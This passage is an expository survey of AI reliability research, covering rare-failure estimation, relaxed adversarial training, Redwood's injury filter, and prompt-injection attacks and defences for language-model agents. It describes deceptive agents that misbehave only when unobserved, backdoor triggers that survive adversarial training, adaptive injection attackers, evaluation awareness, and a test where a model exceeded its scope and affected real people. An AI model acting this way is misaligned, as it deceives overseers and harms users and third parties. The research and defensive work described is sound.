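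A corrupted mentor can set a precedent for a pessimistic agent. If the mentor causes E and the agent still receives reward afterwards, that reward refutes the model that predicted zero reward forever after E. Theorem 11 then no longer protects against E happening again.

In practice, the algorithm of Plaut and colleagues has some protection against false answers, because the agent repeats a harmful action without asking only if the action appears in a nearby record and the predictor also proposes it. But the proof assumes that some policy in the class matches every answer, and one false answer can violate this assumption. The theorem still holds if an adversary corrupts the mentor's whole policy, because it guarantees only that the agent will do nearly as well as the mentor.

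A designer could require a second mentor to confirm any action that is new in a given kind of situation. As with Christiano's three voting agents, this helps only if the same attack cannot reach both mentors.

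## Reducing and estimating failures that testing does not find

An agent that has passed every test may still fail on inputs that nobody tried. Its designer can search for these failures more efficiently, or try to estimate how common they are without finding any.

### What clean trials can rule out

Ruling out a failure rate above one in a million with 95 percent confidence takes about three million random trials without a failure, by the same calculation as for the agent that failed on one input in ten million. If one trial fails, the designer needs about 4.7 million trials in total. If the designer repairs the agent instead of continuing to test it, the result is a new policy, and the count starts again.

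In 2019 the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger worked out what a clean record implies for deployment. Suppose the tester starts out thinking that every failure rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After n clean trials, the chance of at least one failure in the next m episodes is

m / (m + n + 1)

With three million clean trials and a million episodes of real work, the formula gives 25 percent. Reducing this to 1 percent would take 99 million clean trials. A tester with good reason to expect a low failure rate could start from a more optimistic assumption. But the formula also assumes that real episodes resemble the trials, and an adversary will deliberately make them different.

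### Learning where to look from weaker agents

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, tested a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand. It fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so a tester would need about 330,000 random episodes for a 95 percent chance of seeing a fall. That is more than the humanoid needed to learn the task, which took fewer than 300,000 episodes.

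The agent had fallen much more often early in training, and the researchers used this to train a network to predict the chance of a fall from the starting position and the stage of training. To test the finished agent, they drew many random starting positions, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted chance, and repeated this until it fell. They did the same for a simulated car, counting any collision with a wall as a failure. The search figures are medians over five agents.

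| | Humanoid | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find a failure at random | 110,000 | 1,000 |
| Episodes with the predictor | 33 | 5 |
| Time to find a failure at random | 77 hours | 2.7 hours |
| Time with the predictor | 6 minutes | 1.1 minutes |
| Time to train the predictor | 70 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Random episodes to estimate the failure rate within a factor of three | 510,000 | 11,000 |
| Episodes to do so with the predictor | 15,000 | 750 |

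The last two rows concern estimating the failure rate, which is harder than finding a single failure. Uesato and colleagues did this with *importance sampling*, which tests difficult cases more often than they occur and then corrects the estimate to account for this.

Suppose one warehouse layout in a thousand is cluttered, and the robot fails in one cluttered layout in a thousand and nowhere else. Its overall failure rate is one in a million. A tester runs 20,000 episodes, half of them in cluttered layouts, and sees about ten failures. Cluttered layouts were 500 times too common in the test, so each failure counts as 1/500 of a failure. The estimate is 10 × (1/500) / 20,000, or one in a million. Without the predictor, 20,000 random episodes would have had a 2 percent chance of including a failure.

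The estimate is correct on average even if the predictor is bad, but a single estimate may be far off. Suppose the robot has a second fault, as common overall as the first, in layouts that the predictor rates as safe. The tester has about a 1 percent chance of finding it in the 10,000 ordinary episodes. The tester will therefore usually report half the true rate, and will occasionally report a rate about fifty times too high.

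Uesato and colleagues also tried the simpler method of rerunning the starting positions that had caused falls in training. It needed a median of about 10,000 episodes to find a failure. For one agent it found none, because the agent had learned to handle those particular positions.

The predictor can also help a designer choose between agents. Of 50 versions of the humanoid, 36 never fell in random testing, so random testing could not rank those 36. Testing with the predictor selected a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would have chosen.

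*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models, which can give different answers to the same query. The method samples answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweights them to match the original model's probabilities. With 500 samples, it can estimate a chance of harmful output of around one in ten thousand. An ordinary sample of that size would have only a 5 percent chance of containing a harmful answer.

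These methods work if the weaker or less safe version fails in the same ways as the agent under test. An agent that misbehaves only when it believes nobody is testing it may have no weaker version with the same fault.

### Christiano's three techniques

In February 2018 Christiano argued that a search will always miss some failures. If finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds, the 30th takes 34 years, and a search a thousand times larger finds only about ten more. The world is far more complex than any training procedure, so it will eventually produce failures that the designer's adversary could not. Christiano thought that adversarial training, verification and transparency could each help and would work best in combination.

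For adversarial training, he suggested making the adversary's job easier than in his earlier hardening procedure. The adversary could use tools that reveal what the agent is computing. It could win by getting the agent to do a computation that would lead to catastrophe in some other situation. It could also alter some of the agent's internal values, but only within limits, because an adversary that can set every value can always cause a catastrophe.

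Verification can be seen as an extreme form of this help. An interval certificate, for example, covers all the combinations of internal values that real inputs can produce, plus some that they can't. If none of these combinations causes a failure, no real attack can succeed. The main difficulty is deciding what to verify, since nobody can write a formula for "never does anything the overseer would call catastrophic". One possibility is to use a trustworthy model of the overseer as the specification. This model could be much slower than the agent because it would be needed only during verification.

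Transparency means examining the agent's internal computation. Christiano imagined aliens who breed humans to solve mathematical problems. The humans always solve the problems, so the aliens find nothing wrong when they test them. But if the aliens could read the humans' minds, they might find that the humans cooperate only because they expect to die otherwise, and would stop as soon as they saw a chance to escape.

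This example also illustrates his argument that whatever part of an agent causes a malign failure must have been active during training. The robot that hides damaged parcels when nobody is checking has to work out every training day whether anyone is checking. An overseer who can read the robot's computations on ordinary days might notice this without having to imagine the day when the robot misbehaves.

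### Shah's objections

Rohin Shah was glad to see research on all three techniques but doubted that they could provide a strong argument for safety. An adversary would have to find every way the agent could fail, and the designer would have trouble knowing whether it had. Transparency tools might remove some failures, but nobody could guarantee that they reveal every failure in a form people understand.

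Shah also thought that verification would need to query the specification far more often than training does, especially in complex environments. This would take a lot of computation if the specification was a slow model of an overseer. Christiano replied that verification might add little to the total computation if the agent's task is hard to learn and the safety property is easy to satisfy. Shah agreed that the extra computation was therefore not a clear obstacle.

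Shah thought the argument about malign failures assumed that AI systems cannot behave intelligently outside the situations they were trained on. Christiano answered that the argument does not assume this, because an agent may apply its intelligence in new situations, but the parts it uses must have been useful for something in training. Shah accepted this.

The argument narrows the search less for some agents than for others. A language model learns to predict what liars and criminals would write, so its mechanisms for planning a deception are active in training even when it is only predicting text. An overseer who finds these mechanisms still has to determine when the model would use them to pursue its own goals.

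### Describing inputs that nobody can produce

Some inputs are impossible for an adversary to create during training. Christiano gave the example of an agent that behaves well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody had factored at the time. The agent can recognize the factors by multiplying them together, but an adversary would have to find them to trigger the bad behaviour. The agent could pass every test and misbehave years later, when someone published the factors.

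*Relaxed adversarial training*, an idea of Christiano's that Hubinger developed in 2019, asks the adversary only to describe a class of inputs α, such as "inputs that contain the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer then estimates two probabilities, and their product is a penalty on the agent:

P(α occurs in deployment) × P(the agent behaves unacceptably, given α)

If the overseer puts the probability of the described situation at one in ten million and the probability that the agent behaves unacceptably in it at one half, the penalty is their product, one in 20 million. The first probability limits what the adversary gains from far-fetched descriptions. Honest mistakes count as acceptable, so the method targets malign failures.

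The overseer cannot run the agent on inputs that nobody can produce, so it has to predict the agent's behaviour from the agent's internal workings. In Hubinger's scheme, the overseer is an amplified version of the agent and must know more about the agent than the agent knows about itself. If the overseer cannot tell what the agent would do, it should keep the penalty high, so an opaque agent would fail the check even if it were harmless. Hubinger thought the most important condition was that some capable agent is transparent enough to pass and not too hard to find.

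If the agent is already misaligned, an overseer built from it may be misaligned too. Hubinger suggested building the overseer from an earlier version of the agent that the designer trusts. A commenter also warned that training against the check could produce an agent that passes it by merely appearing acceptable. Hubinger agreed that this was a main concern. He hoped to use the check early to enforce some simple property that would prevent the agent from becoming deceptive.

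Hubinger also considered an agent that cannot tell tests from deployment and so misbehaves at random. Suppose it faces three million tests and then a million real episodes, and its goal is to pass every test and then misbehave at least once. Its best strategy is to misbehave about once in 3.5 million episodes. It then has a 42 percent chance of passing the tests and, if it passes, a 25 percent chance of misbehaving in deployment.

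### Redwood's story filter

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety organization, measured how much ordinary adversarial training helps. They trained a text filter rather than a reinforcement learning agent. A language model continued short excerpts from stories, and the filter had to reject any continuation in which a character was injured. If the filter let one through, it counted as a catastrophe.

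The researchers trained the filter on about 166,000 labelled examples and then on three kinds of attack. Contractors wrote descriptions of injuries that the filter missed, another language model paraphrased them, and contractors then wrote more using a tool. It highlighted the words that most affected the filter's estimate of injury and suggested replacements that would lower that estimate.

Adversarial training raised the average time that contractors needed to find a failure with the tool from 13 to 26 minutes. Without the tool, the average rose from 20 to 44 minutes, a factor of 2.2 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 3.5).

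Random testing could not detect an improvement from adversarial training. Among 100,033 new examples, 2,447 contained injuries, and the filter missed two both before and after the training. Two misses are consistent with a true miss rate anywhere between about 0.01 and 0.3 percent. The low rate came mainly from a very strict threshold, at which the filter rejected about a quarter of harmless examples. Readers still liked the filtered stories almost as much as the unfiltered ones.

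Redwood's researchers later wrote that their first blog post about the project had been too positive. They had hoped for a filter that never failed as far as anyone could tell. Using the tool, one of them got an obvious violent death past the filter in about 40 minutes, with the chance of injury rated at 0.1 percent.

They suggested several reasons. The contractors had mostly written borderline cases, such as a vague reference to a past injury, so the filter was trained on few obvious ones. The researchers had also retrained it only once while collecting examples with the tool. They suspected that much of the apparent improvement came from the filter learning to recognize the style of the attacks. The filter was also small, and often failed because of poor reading comprehension. These were benign failures, so the experiment is weak evidence on whether adversarial training can remove malign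 ones.

### Removing a behaviour or hiding it

Christiano warned in 2018 that repeatedly training away the failures an overseer can see might leave only failures it cannot see. He thought that if transparency tools revealed even one potential catastrophe, a cautious designer should treat it as a near miss and rethink the project instead of training it away.

Work on language models since 2024 supports this concern. Researchers have trained models to misbehave when a trigger appears, then tried to remove the behaviour. Adversarial training usually stopped it on the inputs testers found, but not reliably when the real trigger appeared. Some models became better at telling the real trigger from imitations, which made them look safer than they were. In other experiments, penalizing models for stating bad intentions in their written reasoning removed the statements but not all of the misbehaviour.

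Attacks on a model's internal values, an approach Christiano suggested, have removed some hidden behaviours even when the trainers did not know the trigger. The results depend on the model and how it acquired the behaviour. A behaviour that researchers planted may be easier or harder to remove than one that developed during ordinary training.

### Estimating risk from inside the network

Even if nobody can find a failing input, it may be possible to calculate how likely one is. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (Alignment Research Center, 2024) describes a way to attempt this. Christiano founded the center, which works on alignment theory.

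The method needs a *catastrophe detector*, a second network that takes the agent's output and returns 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if not. The designer joins the two networks into one and chooses a distribution of inputs broad enough to include those that lead to catastrophic outputs, even if these are extremely rare. The method then builds a simple statistical model of the likely values in each layer, such as their averages and how they vary together, and calculates each layer's model from the previous one. The model of the last layer gives the probability that the detector returns 1.

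For example, suppose the detector returns 1 only if 20 features are all active, and each is active on 1 percent of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to measure by sampling. But if a single cause activates all 20 together, the probability is 1 percent. An accurate estimate therefore has to account for how the features are related.

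Rare inputs can also cause large errors in the calculation for a single value. Suppose an internal value follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a catastrophe occurs when it exceeds 6. The probability is about one in a billion. Now suppose that one input in a thousand belongs to an unusual group for which the standard deviation is 3. The overall standard deviation rises by less than half a percent, but the probability of a catastrophe rises to about one in 44,000. A bell curve fitted to the values from all inputs would underestimate this probability by a factor of about 20,000.

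The Alignment Research Center argues that rough estimates of failure probability could still expose a deceptive agent. Such an agent would occasionally mistake a test for the real world and act catastrophically. These failures might be far too rare for testers to see, yet much more common than in an agent that never intends harm.

### How well the estimates work

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared estimates of this kind with importance sampling. The methods estimated how often each of three small language models would produce a particular word or word fragment on random inputs. The true probabilities, measured with about 4.3 billion inputs, ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000, but each method could run the model only 65,536 times.

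Two methods used importance sampling to search for inputs that produced the output. A third divided the model's final internal values on each input into two uncorrelated parts, then combined every first part with every second part. This turned 65,536 samples into more than four billion artificial ones. A fourth fitted a bell curve. Both search methods did better than the third, and the fourth was barely better than guessing the same number every time.

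Wu and Hilton still see a reason to develop methods that estimate the probability of failure without searching for failing inputs. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled string of 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given string, but treating the output as random gives that string's probability, 2⁻²⁵⁶. These methods could also improve training. Training a model to reduce an estimate based on failing inputs amounts to adversarial training, whereas training it to reduce an estimate based on its internal values might remove failures that no adversary can find.

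The comparison also gave the search methods an advantage. For the rarest outputs, they often found no examples and estimated the probability as zero, which is dangerous in a safety test. Wu and Hilton removed these zeros by adjusting every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. A developer who does not know the true probabilities cannot make this adjustment.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without the adjustment and added a new method that approaches the rare event in stages. If a tenth of the samples pass each of nine stages, the event's estimated probability is 10⁻⁹. The method samples the model's internal values, so it does not have to find a suitable text.

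The new method gave the most accurate estimates for two of the models and roughly tied with recombining parts on the other. When the scoring penalized underestimates heavily, recombining parts did better because it tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest outputs. A designer deciding whether to release a dangerous system might prefer overestimates.

These tests concern single words from small models, which is far from estimating whether an agent will carry out a harmful plan. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a more recent account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, reports an algorithm that beats sampling on networks with random weights. Trained networks are harder because training gives them structure that the algorithm does not account for. The center hopes to record this structure as it forms, but does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial example.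 It has also spent little time on realistic inputs, which do not follow a known formula.

Any estimate also depends on the chosen distribution of inputs. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often 12 language models use extreme amounts of computing resources, and its results vary substantially with both the model and the distribution of prompts. An adversary can choose a distribution that contains only inputs that cause failures. To protect a robot against every arrangement of crates on 40 floor squares, a designer could give each of the trillion or so layouts an equal probability. If the robot always acts the same way in a given layout, a single bad layout would contribute about one in a trillion to the failure probability, so the estimate would have to be reliable below that level to rule it out.

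## Language-model agents facing hostile content

Most of the agents described so far play games or control simulated robots. The language models behind software agents also learn by model-free methods, but they operate on the open internet, where strangers write much of the models' input.

### How a language model learns from reward

A language model reads a text and assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. Developers first train it to imitate existing text by predicting the next token. They then let it write, score the result, and adjust the model with a policy-gradient method. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token. The reward often arrives only at the end, from a network that predicts people's judgements or a program that checks the answer.

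An agent can also call tools that fetch a web page, open a file or send a message. Each tool's output is added to the text, and the agent continues from there. Nobody can write down the transition rule for this environment, since it would have to predict what every website returns. As with REINFORCE, the update doesn't need this rule. The agent reads the tool outputs during training, but the update changes only the probabilities of the tokens the agent wrote.

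Proximal policy optimization adds a limit on how far each update can go. For each token it maximizes

min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

Here ρ is the token's new probability divided by its probability when the agent wrote it, and A is the advantage, an estimate of how much better the outcome was than expected. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.10, the episode went well, and ε is 0.2. Raising the probability to 0.12 improves the objective, but raising it further does not, so one lucky episode cannot change the policy much.

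Such an agent may contain an implicit world model, but this training doesn't require one or make one readable to the designer. The training also optimizes average performance over the pages and files the agent encountered, few of which came from attackers.

### An environment that strangers can write

Suppose a warehouse manager asks an agent to read the day's email and pay the suppliers' invoices. One message contains an instruction, perhaps invisible to a person, to forward the company's bank details. In a *prompt injection* like this one, someone tries to divert an agent from its user's task by hiding instructions in content the agent reads. Researchers call the injection indirect when the instructions arrive through such content, and direct when they arrive in a message to the model itself.

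The agent receives the manager's request and the supplier's email as parts of one text. Developers mark the source of each part and train the model to obey only some sources, but the distinction it learns can fail on unusual inputs.

Hostile content differs from the disturbed observations in earlier sections in two ways. First, the attacker is not limited to a small budget ε and can write as much as the page or message allows, so certificates for small changes to an image do not apply. Second, the observation is accurate. The email really does contain the words the agent reads, so there is no hidden true state that would reveal the deception.

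An agent that ignores its observations, like the coin toss in the three-state example, is immune to attacks on them. But the manager needs the agent to read the invoices and act on the amounts.

These attacks also work outside the laboratory. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) describes EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an injection extract data without any action by the user.

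Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *CODEL*, sort the defences into three families. Guardrails inspect content before the agent reads it or check the actions it proposes. Runtime methods monitor the agent for abnormal behaviour as it works. One such method, MELON, runs the agent a second time with the user's request masked. If the agent still proposes the same tool call, the content it read probably prompted the call. Methods in the third family train the model to refuse injected instructions.

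### One attempt and a hundred

An attacker who can send one email can usually send more, so a success rate means little without the number of attempts. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the safety report it published with the model in November 2025, gave attack success rates of 4.7 percent for one attempt, 33.6 percent within ten and 63 percent within a hundred.

If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

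1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.047, this gives 38 percent for ten attempts and 99 percent for a hundred. The first figure is close to the measured value for ten attempts, but the second is far above the measured value for a hundred. Some scenarios must therefore be much harder to attack than others.

All three measurements fit a simple model in which attacks never work in 37 percent of scenarios and each attempt works 7.5 percent of the time in the rest. This model gives overall rates of 4.7, 34 and 63 percent. In the vulnerable scenarios, at least one of ten attempts succeeds 54 percent of the time. Other mixtures could also fit, including some in which attacks on the resistant scenarios would succeed after thousands of attempts. Either way, an attacker who can recognize the vulnerable scenarios succeeds much more often than the average rate.

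Later models did better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. The table lists these results beside the older figures.

| Model | Attempts | Attacker's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 63.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 5.5% |
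| Claude Fable 5 | 15 | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 2.0% |

The attacks and scenarios may have changed between the Opus 4.5 test and the later ones, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Small differences in the rates also mean little, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ by 0.2 percentage points even though they are the same underlying model with different safeguards against misuse.

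The result for Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, also limits what the attack success rate could be after a hundred attempts, assuming that each scenario has its own fixed chance of a successful attack and that attempts are independent. The rate would stay at 2 percent if attacks always succeeded in 2 percent of scenarios and never in the rest, and would rise to 12.6 percent if all scenarios were equally vulnerable. Any other mixture would fall between these limits, but an attacker who learns from each failure could exceed the upper limit.

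In a separate test of Opus 5 as a browser agent with its safeguards on, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. If the scenarios were a random sample of those the agent will encounter, this result would put the failure rate below 2.3 percent with 95 percent confidence. The rate could still be 1 percent, which is high for an agent that reads thousands of pages a day.

For OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, Cross reports October 2026 robustness scores of 99.99 percent against direct injection and 97.13 percent against indirect injection. If each hostile page independently had the remaining 2.87 percent chance of succeeding, an agent would have about a 50 percent chance of failing at least once in 24 pages. The Opus 4.5 figures suggest that the real risk varies by task, so an agent would fail sooner on some tasks and much later, or never, on others.

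Developers have since released newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Results for older models do not carry over to them, because each new model is a new policy.

### Training attacker and defender together

Alternating between training the attacker and the defender, which only partly repaired KataGo, is now common for language models. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker model that OpenAI trained through self-play to find weaknesses in its other models before release. *CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail a similar method on a smaller scale.

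CoER treats each task as a *Markov game*, a decision process in which several players act and each has its own reward. The defender is an agent completing a user's task with tools. The attacker has a goal, such as obtaining a one-time password, and can inject text once at each of certain places in the tool outputs. Before each injection, it sees the surrounding text, its earlier attempts and the defender's visible actions, but not the defender's private reasoning. If the defender ignores the first injection, the attacker can write the next one differently.

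When the episode ends, one program checks whether the attack succeeded and another checks whether the defender completed the task. Both can be true, since an agent may buy what the user wanted and still leak the password. The rewards are:

| Outcome | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| Attack fails, task completed | 0.05 | 1 |
| Attack fails, task not completed | 0.05 | −0.2 |
| Attack succeeds | 1 | −1 |

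The attacker earns the 0.05 only if its injections have a valid format. It earns nothing extra for stopping the defender from finishing the task, so this training does not specifically prepare the agent for attackers who only want to disrupt its work.

The rewards also determine how much risk the defender should accept. Suppose it can either give up, which earns −0.2, or carry on, which earns −1 if it falls for an injection and 1 if it completes the task. If it falls for an injection with probability q and otherwise completes the task, carrying on earns 1 − 2q on average, so it should carry on whenever q is below 0.6. A designer who wanted the agent to give up at a 1 percent risk would need a penalty of about 119 instead of 1. The chosen values suit an agent that has to be useful despite frequent attacks, but not one for which a single successful attack would be catastrophic.

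Training has three stages:

1. **Give the attacker a start.** Two stronger language models attack the untrained defender. The attacker learns to imitate the attacks that worked, because an attacker that never succeeds would get almost no useful reward.
2. **Train both by reinforcement learning.** Attacker and defender each learn with proximal policy optimization. They play some episodes against each other's latest version and others against saved earlier versions, so that the defender keeps practising against old attacks and the attacker meets varied defenders. The defender also trains on fixed attacks and on tasks with no attack.
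3. **Show the defender how to succeed.** Saved attackers attack two stronger models, called teachers. The researchers keep episodes in which a teacher completed the task safely, add some successful episodes in which no injection appeared, and train the defender to imitate all 5,760 of them.

The defender was Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small model. In the main test, a trained attacker with fixed weights adapted its injections during each of 1,187 tasks. The results are averages over three runs.

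| Defender's training | Attack success | Task completed safely under attack | Task completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3% | 39.6% | 77.9% |
| Reinforcement learning against fixed attacks | 31.0% | 46.7% | 75.6% |
| Joint training, latest opponents only | 28.1% | 52.9% | 80.0% |
| Joint training with earlier opponents | 25.8% | 54.8% | 79.2% |
| All three stages | 0.2% | 76.2% | 80.5% |

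The untrained model completed 61.1 percent of the attacked tasks, but only 39.6 percent safely. In more than a fifth of cases, it did what both the user and the attacker wanted, so a user who looked only at the result might not have noticed the attack.

After joint reinforcement learning, the attacker still succeeded about a quarter of the time, and the large drop came with the third stage. To separate the causes, the researchers compared models trained with the same teachers and the same amount of demonstration data. Demonstrations under fixed attacks lowered the untrained model's failure rate to 15 percent, and demonstrations under the trained attackers lowered it to 6 percent. For the jointly trained model, the rates were 9 and 0.25 percent. The trained attackers were therefore useful both as opponents and for producing better demonstrations, but the method also depends on teachers that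 can already resist them.

### Attackers unlike those in training

GPT-5.4, a different language model, wrote the adaptive attacks in AgentLAB, an outside benchmark. The attacks succeeded in 37.4 percent of cases against the untrained defender, 15.8 percent against the jointly trained one, and 14.1 percent against the fully trained one.

The third stage had cut attack success from 25.8 to 0.2 percent in the main test, but it hardly helped on AgentLAB. The demonstrations may have taught the defender to recognize the style of the attackers that produced them, as Redwood's researchers suspected had happened with their story filter. AgentLAB's tasks also differ from those in the main test, so the change of attacker may not be the only cause. The 14.1 percent figure is probably more relevant to someone deploying the agent, since real attackers will not have taken part in its training.

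The defender did better on benchmarks with prepared attacks. Training reduced attack success from 31.8 to 2.5 percent on AgentDyn and from 22.7 to 2.0 percent on the stronger attacks in InjecAgent.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues also had four saved attackers make two attempts each on every task. The share of tasks with at least one success rose from 0.25 percent after the first attempt to 4.97 percent after the eighth. Eight independent attempts at the initial rate would give 2 percent. The measured rate was higher because later attackers succeeded where the first had not, whereas the rates with Opus 4.5 were below the independent prediction because some scenarios resisted repeated attempts. A tester who repeats one attack many times can therefore miss weaknesses that a few different attackers would find.

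The researchers then took an attacker saved during joint training and trained it further against the frozen defender. The attacker's success rate peaked at 0.59 percent. This is the right kind of test, but some of the attackers that broke the repaired versions of KataGo started much earlier or trained separately. CoER's attacker and defender also share a base model, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that attackers built on other models might expose weaknesses this one misses.

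### Making the model ignore what should not matter

*Activation consistency training*, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, needs no learned attacker. The trainer takes an ordinary prompt and a second version with added text that should make no difference, such as a user's mistaken opinion or an attempt to talk the model out of its rules. The model processes both, and training reduces the difference between its internal values on the part of the text that they share:

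loss = average over layers and shared tokens of | h(altered prompt) − h(ordinary prompt) |²

Here h is the model's internal values at a given layer and token. The trainer holds the values for the ordinary prompt fixed, so the model learns to treat the altered prompt like the ordinary one rather than the reverse. The smoothness penalty for robots is similar, but it compares actions instead of internal values and searches for the worst disturbance within a known range.

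The method needs no reward and no demonstrations from a stronger model, because it uses the model's own response to the ordinary prompt as the training target. The drawback is that training also preserves any faults in that response.

The researchers compared it with training the model to give the same written answer to both prompts. The two methods stopped the model from agreeing with users' mistakes about equally well, but matching the written answers worked better against attempts to make the model break its rules. Neither test involved an agent with tools.

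A trainer could use activation consistency against prompt injection by pairing a clean web page with a copy containing an injection. But an agent must respond to most changes in a page, such as a new price, so the trainer has to decide which changes it should ignore. If the altered pages come from a fixed collection, the model may also learn to ignore only injections like those in the collection. CoER's attacker keeps producing new ones, which requires training a second model and checking the outcome of every episode.

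### How much the measured rates show

A defence may have a low attack success rate on a fixed benchmark only because it recognizes that benchmark's attacks. Yang and colleagues tested this by rewriting 48 injections from AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark. They kept the attacker's goal, the injection's position and the target tool, but made the text fit more naturally into the agent's work, so that the harmful step came later.

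| Defence | Successes with original attacks | Successes with rewritten attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign | 3 of 48 | 10 of 48 |
| PIGuard | 7 of 48 | 16 of 48 |
| TSGuard | 4 of 48 | 26 of 48 |

TSGuard performed better than PIGuard on the original attacks but much worse on the rewritten ones, so a fixed test can rank defences in the wrong order.

Yang and colleagues' method, CoDeL, searches for injections that the current defender still follows, favouring those that take effect after a delay, and trains the defender against them. It lowered the average attack success rate across three benchmarks from 36.4 to 4.2 percent.

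Feedback also helps attackers. CoER's attacker succeeded against the untrained model in 38.8 percent of cases when it could see the effects of its earlier attempts, compared with 29.6 percent when it could not. An attacker who hides an injection on a public web page usually gets less feedback than this, but one who exchanges messages with the agent may get as much. OpenAI also considers common robustness benchmarks saturated, meaning its latest models now do too well on them for the results to be very informative.

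Much of the evidence on leading models comes from the companies that sell them. An outside firm built the benchmark in the first table, which helps, but developers choose which results to publish and which safeguards to switch on. The zero in 129 scenarios applies to a model inside Anthropic's own browser product, not to the same model in another company's software without those safeguards.

The models may also recognize that they are being tested. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated audits of its behaviour. In 43 percent of the transcripts, it found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a choice. The figure for Opus 5 was 32 percent. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how much this changes the model's behaviour,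 or in which direction. The audits did not test prompt injection, and a model that suspects a test might be more or less careful with hostile content. Still, a rate measured in tests may not hold in ordinary use.

A defence can also lower attack success by leaving the agent unable to do most tasks. In CoER's comparison, adaptive attacks on an earlier system called Lifelong Defender succeeded 2.4 percent of the time, but the system completed only 7.6 percent of tasks when it wasn't under attack. For Meta-SecAlign, the figures were 9.7 and 13.4 percent. These systems started from different base models, so the defences may not explain all of the low task completion. GLM-5.2, one of CoER's teachers, had an attack success rate of 0.4 percent and completed 86 percent of tasks, so an agent can resist attacks and still complete most tasks.

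CoER made the small model more useful on average, but in one set of travel tasks its third stage lowered safe completion by 15 percentage points without making attacks less successful. A buyer comparing agents should look at the share of tasks each completes safely, with and without attacks, as well as how often attacks succeed.

### Harm without an attacker

An agent can also do harm on the internet when nobody has tried to divert it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards against cyber misuse were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope and took actions that affected real people and organizations. The institute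 reported the incident in August 2026, and internet access is no longer standard in its cyber tests.

These failures are hard to classify as benign or malign. The model was competently pursuing a task people had given it, but by means they would have rejected. Training against prompt injection does not address this, because there is no injected instruction to refuse. Limits on which sites and tools an agent can reach apply whether the harmful action comes from an attacker's instruction or the agent's own attempt to finish its task.
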